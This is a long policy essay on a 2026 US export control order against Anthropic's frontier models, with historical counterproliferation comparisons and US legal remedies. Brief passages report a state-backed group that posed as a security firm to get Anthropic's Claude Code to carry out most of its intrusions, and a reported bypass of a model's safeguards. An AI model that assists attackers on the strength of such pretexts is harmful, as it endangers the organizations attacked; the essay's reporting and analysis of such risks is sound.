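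Two days later the leaders had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but the lunch produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the proposal included structured access to advanced models and chip controls that shut out adversaries. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says the European leaders and the companies did not discuss the order itself.

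Lutnick lifted the controls for everyone on June 30, as the officials had predicted. Anthropic and the administration resumed expanding Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic had planned to give Mythos to 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. But Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that partners wanted to help set the standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

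### Plans for independence

Politicians in several countries concluded, as Cherwell had in 1941, that it was risky to depend on another country. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong" if countries accepted the situation and did not diversify, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight".

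As in 1946, some of the plans predated the cutoff. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. Canada published a national AI strategy with similar aims in the week of the order. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes both. Lutnick's letter strengthened the case for both plans, but it can't have caused them.

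Britain's plans changed less than its ministers' speeches suggested. The government told the Lords it was investing £1.6 billion, with £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for AI hardware. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, said the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister promised only to take the idea back to her department. She said the government aimed to control parts of the supply chain that other countries can't do without. A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK separately announced plans to design what they called Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

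Training such a model takes many advanced chips, which the United States also controls. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether an administration that had just refused allies access to Fable would sell them enough chips to train a copy. But the allies have something to bargain with. The German Marshall Fund points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control crucial parts of chip production, and argues that no export control regime for frontier AI will work without them. After the war, Britain bargained with its claim on Congolese uranium and got some technical information in return. In June 2026, by contrast, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while they still had no access to the models.

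Singapore's government was less alarmed. MDDI (2026), its digital ministry, told parliament that frontier models matter for uses such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses are a small part of demand. It planned to work with several suppliers and to be "realistic" about American controls. This policy is sensible for most offices and hospitals, but less reassuring for a cyber defender whose attacker has a better model.

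The allies' access remained uncertain even after the controls ended. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first letting the AI Security Institute test it, though it had given access to similar American bodies, according to a Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had recently paused some outside cyber tests after a security failure, which may partly explain the decision but does not explain why British and American testers were treated differently. ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks, but still had no access to the new version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute said that any British AI strategy relying on the AI Security Institute beyond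 the next two years was "unserious".

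## What do other counterproliferation cases show, and does the comparison fit AI?

Counterproliferation means active measures to stop particular states or groups from acquiring dangerous weapons or the knowledge to build them. Its history gives only limited support for barring foreign nationals from frontier AI. The most famous nuclear theft by a foreign employee happened at a company that had evaded a rule on foreign staff, so such a rule can be worth having. But the thief's country needed years of engineering and thousands of imported parts before it could use what he took, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run them. AI chips resemble nuclear equipment much more closely than models do.

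### The argument for denying access early

Dangerous capabilities spread through people and know-how as well as equipment. Once a hostile government has learned how to build something, nobody can take that knowledge away. Supporters of early denial therefore want officials to refuse access before they know who is a threat, even though this shuts out many innocent people.

American officials reasoned this way about the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need. In a February 1960 report, the contractor Union Carbide estimated that even a country with little industry could use centrifuges to make bomb material in about eight years if an industrial country helped it. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that secrecy would work, because a country like Switzerland could develop the machines by itself.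 He still thought secrecy was "worth trying" (Burr, 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*).

By 1961 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed to classify their centrifuge research. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons information. But news of the classification talks leaked, and the press coverage drew worldwide attention to how promising centrifuges were.

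Several people have applied counterproliferation reasoning to AI. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed tracking advanced chips and guarding model weights to keep both from rogue actors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) favors controlled access for the most advanced systems, on the ground that "frontier capability released globally can be absorbed, copied, or distilled".

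Critics answer that the United States has no monopoly to protect. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, calls belief in such a monopoly "one of the greatest flaws in export control practice". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) concede in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that a model with strong hacking abilities could help a hostile actor if its safeguards failed, but they object that a deployed commercial model "is not enriched uranium".

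### What A. Q. Khan could reach

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in May 1972. FDO worked for UCN, the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium. Khan had lived in Europe for eleven years and spoke Dutch and German.

Urenco already required anyone from outside the three countries to get approval from a joint committee of the three governments before working with sensitive centrifuge information. According to Albright's *Peddling Peril*, FDO avoided the committee by estimating that Khan would see only material below the level that required its approval. A classified Dutch report of 1979 found it "highly unlikely" that the responsible ministry would have approved him. The BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, had checked his background and found nothing suspicious.

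Khan soon had more access than his job required. He visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting, and in late 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced German centrifuge designs that he was translating into Dutch, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). He worked in a restricted building that staff called the "brain box". He also took documents home, and FDO let his wife translate some of them although she had no clearance.

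Khan's own clearance is uncertain. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a file in the British national archives, says at one point that he could see nothing above "restricted" and at another that he was cleared for "secret". Either way, the joint committee never approved him.

Khan's motives are also disputed. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer help. The Dutch investigators thought he was probably not a plant, while Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him early in his time at FDO. On December 15, 1975, he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

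### The warnings

People around Khan noticed a good deal before he left:

- In 1974 a UCN employee found that Khan had been making inquiries at German and Swiss suppliers. He assumed that FDO had a centrifuge project of its own.
- In 1975 Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, twice phoned its parent company anonymously to report his suspicions of a foreign colleague.
- In August 1975 a Pakistani diplomat asked a company for a power converter of a kind that another firm had developed specifically for Urenco. The news reached UCN.
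- That fall a French company received an order from the Pakistani embassy in Brussels that was plainly based on a UCN report, and UCN officials overheard Khan asking suppliers suspicious questions at a trade fair in Basel.

In October FDO moved him away from enrichment work. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister, had the BVD follow him but decided against an immediate arrest. Lubbers was worried about Urenco's American and Japanese competitors, and later said he "did not think about proliferation at that very moment".

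The failure after Khan left was arguably worse. The Dutch government neither investigated what he might have taken nor told Britain or West Germany. Hansard (1979) records a British member of Parliament still asking in December 1979 why the Dutch had kept quiet "for four long years". FDO had sent Khan a testimonial wishing him luck, "perhaps for the benefit of your country". He wrote to former colleagues for more centrifuge details and continued to visit the Netherlands.

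Veerman fared worse. In September 1976 he gave the parent company's management a specific account of his suspicions, with a BVD officer in the room. FDO dismissed him in 1978, and in 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found that his reports had probably contributed to his dismissal. He was later seen as a hero, but *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a Dutch Ministry of the Interior memo on its inquiry into his treatment, cites a biographer who doubts that listening to him would have stopped Khan. That seems right if his first detailed report came nine months after Khan had left, but Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had warned his superiors earlier.

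Lubbers later blamed the CIA, saying it had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him. Laufer reports two such requests in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The claim is doubtful for 1975, because the CIA's station chief in the Netherlands at the time told Albright he had not known Khan's name.

### Why the conviction did not stand

In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan of nuclear espionage in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. In 1985 he won his appeal because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not try again, since they could not serve papers on a man under Pakistani guard or recover the documents he had taken. Two companies charged alongside him, FDO and a supplier of centrifuge parts, were acquitted, according to the antinuclear group WISE.

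The reversal was procedural, so it does not show whether Khan was a spy, but the official evidence was weaker than his reputation suggests. In its published report, the government could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it on, though it thought it plausible that Pakistan had benefited through him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. The criminal file has since disappeared.

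### Would a rule on foreigners have stopped him?

A nationality rule would probably have stopped Khan if FDO had followed the one it had. This is a problem for critics of such rules, because the check on Khan as an individual found nothing. *Part 1* explains that security vetting and nonproliferation had different purposes. Officials assumed that anyone with a clearance could see centrifuge designs, and nobody reviewed Khan again after India's nuclear test gave Pakistan a much stronger reason to want them.

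But Urenco's rule required three governments to consider a particular person before he started a particular job, which is not the same as a ban. Ordinary limits on access would also have helped, whatever his nationality, because a metallurgist had no need to spend 16 days alone with another country's designs.

Pakistan also needed foreign suppliers to make use of what Khan stole. Khan wrote that without them the project "would have been aborted at the very early stages", because Pakistani industry could not make the parts. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s, roughly a decade after he left Europe. His later customers depended on imports too. Libya ordered components for 10,000 advanced centrifuges, about a million parts, and in October 2003 a German ship carrying components for 1,000 machines was stopped on its way there.

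Governments had chances to interrupt this trade for almost thirty years and missed most of them. They would have far fewer chances to intervene if an AI model were stolen.

### Qian Xuesen and the cost of exclusion

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China on a scholarship in the 1930s, earned a doctorate at Caltech and worked on rockets during the Second World War. As the war ended, he helped with the military's effort to send American scientists to Germany, according to Day's *A dragon in winter*. In 1949 he applied for US citizenship.

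The next year the FBI accused Qian of having belonged to the Communist Party, which he denied, and the government revoked his security clearance. He took this as an unforgivable insult and decided to go back to China, according to an essay hosted by Seton Hall University. The government then kept him in the country for five years. The common short account, that the United States expelled him, omits this period. Some officials wanted him out as a suspected communist, while others thought he already knew too much to leave. He sailed in 1955.

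He went on to direct China's first missile research academy, but China also had Soviet technology and a leadership that put missiles near the top of its priorities. Arms Control Wonk's *Qian Xuesen (1911-2009)* (2009) called a *New York Times* obituary's claim that he had "single-handedly led" the country's rocket programs grossly inaccurate.

His main value to China was probably his training and his ability to build and run a research organization. By the time he left, he had spent five years without access to classified work. A 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing wrongly suggested that he took the Titan missile with him. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the first Titan development contract dates from October 1955, after he had left.

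China would very likely have built ballistic missiles without Qian, though probably later, and nobody can say how much later. His exclusion seems to have mattered mostly because it changed where he worked. His citizenship application suggests he planned to stay, although he later gave mixed signals about his intentions.

Qian's case is more troubling for AI policy than Khan's. Officials took away Qian's work because they thought he was a risk, and then had no good way to keep his knowledge in the country. A laboratory that bars a Chinese researcher from its models has the same problem, and it cannot detain her for five years while her knowledge goes out of date.

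### The fight over encryption

Frontier models are software, so controls on code are in some ways a closer precedent than either man's case. Until 1996 the US Munitions List covered most strong encryption, and exporting it generally required a license from the State Department.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges. By that time MIT Press had published the source code as a book, which readers abroad could scan back into a computer.

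Daniel J. Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he would need a license, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the suit ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the question, although people often cite the 1999 decision as the one that ended the controls. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

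The government changed the controls in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of most commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. An essay in Foreign Policy In Focus attributes this to a realization that nobody could contain published mathematics. That was one reason, and another was heavy lobbying by American software companies, which were losing sales to foreign competitors. In January 2000 Commerce allowed exports of mass-market encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, and lifted most restrictions on public source code.

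For most of the 1990s, the controls kept strong encryption out of the standard foreign versions of American browsers and other software, which probably made foreign communications easier for US intelligence to read. But they did not stop anyone determined to encrypt, since PGP was free and foreign companies sold hundreds of alternatives.

The export controls on encryption also left lasting security flaws. American companies shipped "export-grade" products with deliberately weak keys, and many websites and browsers still supported those keys long after the law had changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force connections to use them, including connections between Americans and American websites. Chicago Policy Review predicts something similar for AI, with allies receiving weaker or more closely monitored versions of the best models. AI developers can update hosted models centrally,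 so they should find it easier than browser makers did to remove old restrictions.

### The rules on intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate export controls, added rules on "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defenses to extract data or take control. The rules were meant to restrict companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. They mostly covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate such software, and the technology for developing it.

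BIS proposed its version in 2015, and security researchers objected strongly. Defenders also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real or to test a client's network. Under the proposal, an American company might have needed a license to discuss a newly found flaw with its own foreign engineers. Commerce withdrew the proposal.

The essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, which presents the episode as a failure, leaves out later changes to the rules. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to attacks, and BIS adopted a narrower version that took effect in 2022. It allows most exports without a license and mainly restricts sales to governments and countries of concern. Some other members had used the original rules effectively. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export license of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments, so the company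 had to seek approval for individual sales.

The 2015 proposal had much the same fault as the June 2026 order, because it would have restricted defenders and foreign colleagues along with attackers. The later rules work better because a spyware vendor has a product, a contract and a known customer, so officials can judge a sale without regulating everyone who knows how to write an exploit.

### How closely does AI resemble nuclear technology?

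| | Centrifuges | AI chips | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottlenecks | Special metals, precision parts and uranium | A few advanced factories and their equipment | Chips and power for training; much less to run a stolen copy |
| Ease of copying | Easy for drawings, hard for working machines | Very hard | Easy with the weights; slower and less complete through distillation |
| Tacit knowledge, learned by doing | Essential | Essential | Needed for training, much less for running a copy |
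| Rival producers | A handful of governments in 1960 | A few companies, mostly in the US and allied countries | Several American and Chinese laboratories, some publishing their weights |
| Civilian use | Reactor fuel, for few customers | Data centers and many other uses | Hundreds of millions of users |
| How long a lead lasts | Often a decade or more | Probably years | Often months |

The most important difference between the nuclear cases and AI is how easily a trained model can be copied. Khan's blueprints were only instructions for building a machine, whereas someone who steals model weights has most or all of a working system. Foreign Policy In Focus describes a trained model as a file that someone can send in seconds. A frontier model would probably take longer, since its weights can fill a terabyte or more, but even a slow transfer takes far less time than building an enrichment plant.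 It is therefore more important to protect the weights from theft in the first place, because catching the thief later is less useful.

A foreign government that wants to train the next generation of models needs researchers with tacit knowledge, such as which methods fail and how to keep a huge training run going. Excluding foreign researchers might keep some of that knowledge in the country, or it might send it abroad with them, as happened with Qian.

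A hosted model is easier to control than a centrifuge in one respect. Chicago Policy Review notes that a developer can cut off a user at any time, whereas a supplier cannot remotely switch off a machine it has sold to a foreign plant. But cutting off access does not affect capabilities that foreign laboratories have already developed or copied.

The number of rivals is the biggest problem for early denial. In 1960 the United States could get most of the Western research classified by asking three friendly governments. By contrast, the day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and advertised that customers anywhere could run it. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models had under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, and that in 2026 they had about 61 percent of usage among the top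 models. These figures measure popularity, which depends heavily on price, so they do not show that the models could match Mythos 5 at hacking.

A test by Britain's AI Security Institute provides better evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had succeeded more often. A control on Anthropic alone therefore denied attackers some advantage, but not the general capability.

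Chips fit the nuclear comparison much better. They are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and the factories depend on equipment from a few suppliers. Smugglers can move some chips, but the number needed for a large data center is hard to hide.

Analysts disagree about whether chip controls have worked. Foreign Policy In Focus says limits on advanced chipmaking equipment have slowed China's progress toward high-end computing. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and that the pressure may have pushed China to build cheaper systems of its own. Both could be right, because the first claim is about computing power and the second is about models, and Chinese laboratories might have narrowed the gap faster with more chips. The narrowing shows that a lead in hardware does not guarantee an equally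 large lead in models.

Governments have seen what missiles and chemical weapons do, but Lewis also argues that no comparable real-world examples exist for AI. He has a point about deaths on that scale, but the claim was already out of date for cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported with high confidence that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

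The attackers posed as a legitimate security firm running authorized tests. This supports the case for restricting dangerous capabilities, but not for basing the restrictions on nationality, which such a group could also fake.

### Did the AI companies ask for this?

Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* argues that the AI laboratories gave the government a case for controlling them. The paper concerns Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but its argument applies equally to the June order. It says frontier companies spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and presenting themselves as its responsible stewards, which also helped keep competitors out. On this argument, if AI really is that powerful, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a private company does. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes Peter Girnus, who blamed Anthropic for the June order,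 making the point more bluntly: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand."

Much of this is true. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so it had little reason to be surprised when officials believed it. A company also can't expect the public to treat its warnings as expert evidence only when they support its plans, and to dismiss them as marketing otherwise. But commercial motives don't make a warning false, and Amodei's comparison with North Korea was about selling chips, where the nuclear analogy is strongest.

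Anthropic's best defense is that someone can favor controls and still oppose arbitrary ones. In an essay published in June, before the order, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* quotes his conditions: the power should cover only four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three), draw on third-party assessment, and include "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

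Forecast International suggests that the essay could have hurt Anthropic in court, since the order concerned one of the four risks and apparently began with a finding by an outside researcher. But the order only partly matches the essay. The researcher worked for Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and develops its own models, so Amazon was hardly an independent assessor. Officials reportedly told Amodei that the National Security Agency had verified the bypass, which is stronger support, but Lutnick's letter gave the company no facts to answer. The quoted passage also does not call for sorting users or employees by nationality.

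Congress had never created the power Amodei described. Lutnick used export law, which doesn't require third-party assessment or include the kind of safeguard against favoritism that Amodei wanted. Graylin and Rosenwasser are therefore wrong to write that the administration "invoked exactly that authority" days after Amodei endorsed it. A company's warnings can support a finding that its model is dangerous, but they can't turn a prompt to a hosted model into an export, so Girnus's term "legal predicate" is also too strong.

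## How can a company or a researcher challenge a restriction today?

A company that receives a letter like Lutnick's can apply for a license, appeal to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), or sue. None of these is likely to restore access within weeks. BIS decides appeals against its own actions, and Congress has removed the ordinary court review available against most federal agencies. A foreign researcher whom the letter bars from her project has even fewer options, because her employer receives the letter and would hold any license.

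Anthropic got its models back in June 2026 by negotiating, which is easier for a company whose models the government uses than for a small developer.

### Applying for a license

The only remedy in the letter is a license application. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton issued in 1995, sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to send an application to the Defense, Energy and State Departments, which then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee, then to more senior officials and finally to the President. Only the agencies can escalate a disagreement. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time officials spend waiting for more information.

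If BIS intends to refuse a license application, it has to give the applicant its reasons, as far as national security allows, and wait 20 days for a reply. Anthropic would probably have learned more from such a notice than it did from the June letter. But applying for a license doesn't test whether BIS had the power to require one. BIS would also have started from a presumption of denial under the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited.

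### Appealing to BIS

The rules on appeals are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, a part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). "Any person directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action of BIS can ask the Under Secretary who heads the bureau to reconsider it. The rules exclude four kinds of action:

- issuing or changing a regulation,
- penalties and orders that deny someone export privileges, with some exceptions,
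- decisions on requests to come off certain lists of restricted companies, and
- decisions on whether one license exception covers certain military equipment.

Is-informed letters are not among the exclusions, so a company can probably appeal one. The government would have difficulty arguing that such a letter is really a regulation, because the military-intelligence rule treats a notice to one company and an amendment to the regulations as alternatives.

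It is harder to say whether Part 756 covers the June letter, because it applies to actions "taken by BIS" and Lutnick, who runs the whole Commerce Department, sent the letter himself. He was using a power that the regulations give to BIS, so it is reasonable to treat the letter as a BIS action. An appeal would then have gone to Kessler, who would have had to overrule his own boss to grant it.

The appeal must reach the Under Secretary within 45 days of the date on the notice. For the letter of June 12, the deadline was July 27, almost four weeks after Lutnick lifted the controls. The restriction stays in force during an appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. He can refuse a hearing and rely on information the company has never seen. He has no fixed deadline and only has to decide "within a reasonable time", and his decision is final.

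An appeal can still be useful because the Under Secretary must answer in writing and give reasons. Lutnick's letter included no facts to support its finding of risk, so even an unsuccessful appeal might have forced the government to state some. An appeal could also help the company later in court, where a judge might otherwise ask why it had not tried the agency first.

### The court review that Congress removed

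The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 is the main law on how federal agencies make decisions. It requires them to ask for public comment on most new rules. It also lets people harmed by an agency's action ask a court to set that action aside, for example because the agency ignored the evidence, skipped a required step or went beyond its legal powers.

Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), set out in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, exempts nearly everything Commerce does under ECRA from both requirements. Its two exceptions would not help a company in Anthropic's position. The exemption is much older than ECRA. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2002) shows nearly the same words in the 1979 export statute, which the National Academies noted was the only major export control statute to exempt Commerce in this way.

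One argument for the exemption is that export decisions often depend on secret intelligence and on relations with other governments, which judges are badly placed to assess. Another is that if exporters could get a control suspended while a court considered it, the goods might be in China before the court ruled. This second argument is weaker for a hosted model, which a company can switch off at any time, and for employees who already work in the United States.

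A company or researcher can still bring two kinds of claim: that the government violated the Constitution, or that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave it. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court said that Congress must be very clear if it wants to stop courts from hearing constitutional claims, and section 4821 mentions only the APA.

### How hard it is to show that Commerce exceeded its powers

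Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region, brought the second kind of claim. In July 2020 the Commerce Department alleged that Changji had used forced labor by members of Muslim minorities and put it on the Entity List, which generally stops a foreign company from receiving American exports. Changji disputed the allegation and sued.

Changji had a respectable legal argument that Commerce could not use the list to punish human rights abuses. ECRA requires Commerce to list foreign parties that are a threat under a particular paragraph of the statute, which covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and critical infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different paragraph.

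The company lost in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), set out three things that a challenger must show:

1. Any bar on court review is implied, and Congress did not state it expressly.
2. There is no other procedure for reviewing the claim.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific statutory prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

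The court decided the case on the third condition. ECRA did not forbid Commerce to list human rights abusers, and a catch-all clause lets the department take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute if that action is not prohibited by law. The court also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security. Katsas repeated an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a last attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

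Since then the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in ordinary cases, which may weaken parts of the reasoning but not the main obstacle. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Court also required a specific statutory prohibition and used the same football comparison.

This standard is particularly bad for anyone challenging a letter like the one Anthropic received. The best evidence that prompting a hosted model is not an export comes from BIS's regulations and its opinions on cloud computing, but Katsas doubted that an agency's violation of its own regulations could support an *ultra vires* claim. ECRA also doesn't bar Commerce from controlling services, and the court treated the statute's silence as room for the agency to act.

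A challenger would do better to argue that section 4817 requires an interagency process to identify an emerging technology before Commerce imposes interim controls on it. The government could reply that the catch-all clause supplies the missing authority, or that the military-intelligence rule was enough by itself. The June order may therefore have exceeded Commerce's powers in a way that no court would have corrected.

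### The customer that sued

On June 23, Legion LegalTech sued the government in the federal trial court in Washington over the June order. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the San Jose company builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and its software team includes Canadians working in Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

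Legion wanted the court to set the order aside and said it would ask for an injunction in the meantime. It argued that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its authority under three statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

| Statute | Legion's argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA | The order went beyond the statute, because using a model over the internet is not a release of its technology | It would have to meet the strict *ultra vires* test |
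| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The models and their outputs are "informational materials", which the government may not restrict | Lutnick did not use this act, although section 4817 borrows its exemption |
| APA | The order was unlawful agency action | Section 4821 removes APA review |

Legion also had to show standing, meaning that the order had injured it and that a ruling in its favor would help. The government could have argued that Anthropic, not Lutnick, had cut off Legion's American staff, since the letter restricted only foreigners. The Canadian developers were a better basis for the suit because the letter barred them directly.

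The claim of existential harm was also open to doubt. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the shutdown, as TechSpot noted, so Legion had run its business without the model until that week.

No judge ruled on these arguments, almost certainly because Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which left nothing to suspend or set aside. Courts sometimes continue with a case like this if the government could easily repeat what it did. In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List although the government had taken him off it. A future plaintiff could argue that an 18-day control ends too soon for any court to review it, and that Commerce never gave up the power to impose another.

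### Anthropic's win in California

Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon show what a company can do when ordinary review is available. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under section 3252 of Title 10, which lets it exclude suppliers from certain national security systems. Congress wrote the law to protect those systems from sabotage by an adversary.

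The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic. The memorandum is dated March 2, one business day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly announced the designation. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, who did not write one.

The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during military operations. But Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

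Lin found for Anthropic on several grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its policy in public. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance".
- **Due process.** Anthropic had no notice of the case against it and no chance to answer before the government acted. It learned the factual basis only after suing.
- **The APA.** Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and its reasons appeared to be a pretext.

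Anthropic lost its claim that President Trump acted *ultra vires* when he told every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Anthropic's argument differed from Changji's, but it failed even though the record otherwise strongly favored the company.

The government had already appealed the temporary injunction Lin issued in March. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit decided a related case.

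### Anthropic's loss in Washington

The related case concerned a second exclusion, which the Pentagon imposed under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

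On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas, who had also written the *Changji* decision, wrote for the majority, which found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Within a month, two courts had reached opposite results in much the same dispute under different laws.

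Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the company never got the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number to base a prediction on.

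### Why these rulings do not settle the export question

Neither court considered whether using a hosted model is an export. The Pentagon was choosing its own suppliers, while Lutnick was restricting what a company could provide to anyone.

Lin used the APA to reach several of her most important findings: that the Pentagon had misread its statute, skipped steps and given contrived reasons. In an export case, section 4821 would also block all three arguments against a BIS letter unless the error was extreme enough to count as *ultra vires*.

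The constitutional findings could apply to the June order, but its facts are less favorable to Anthropic. The President and Hegseth had publicly attacked the company when they announced its punishment. Lutnick's letter contained nothing comparable, so Anthropic would have needed other evidence that the real motive was to punish it for its views. Lin also accepted that a real emergency can justify acting before hearing objections, and the government had a better claim of urgency in June because Amazon had just reported a way around the safeguards of a model already in public use.

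The government would find it harder to explain why a hearing could not follow soon afterward. Officials could have restricted the models on Friday and given Anthropic their unclassified evidence on Monday.

A constitutional claim can also help a challenger obtain more evidence. Judges usually decide an APA case on the documents the agency compiled, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that courts in its region typically let constitutional challengers seek further evidence. Michael's "very close" email was not in the agency's record. Anthropic supplied it from its own files, but a company suspicious of an export order might need evidence from the government's files.

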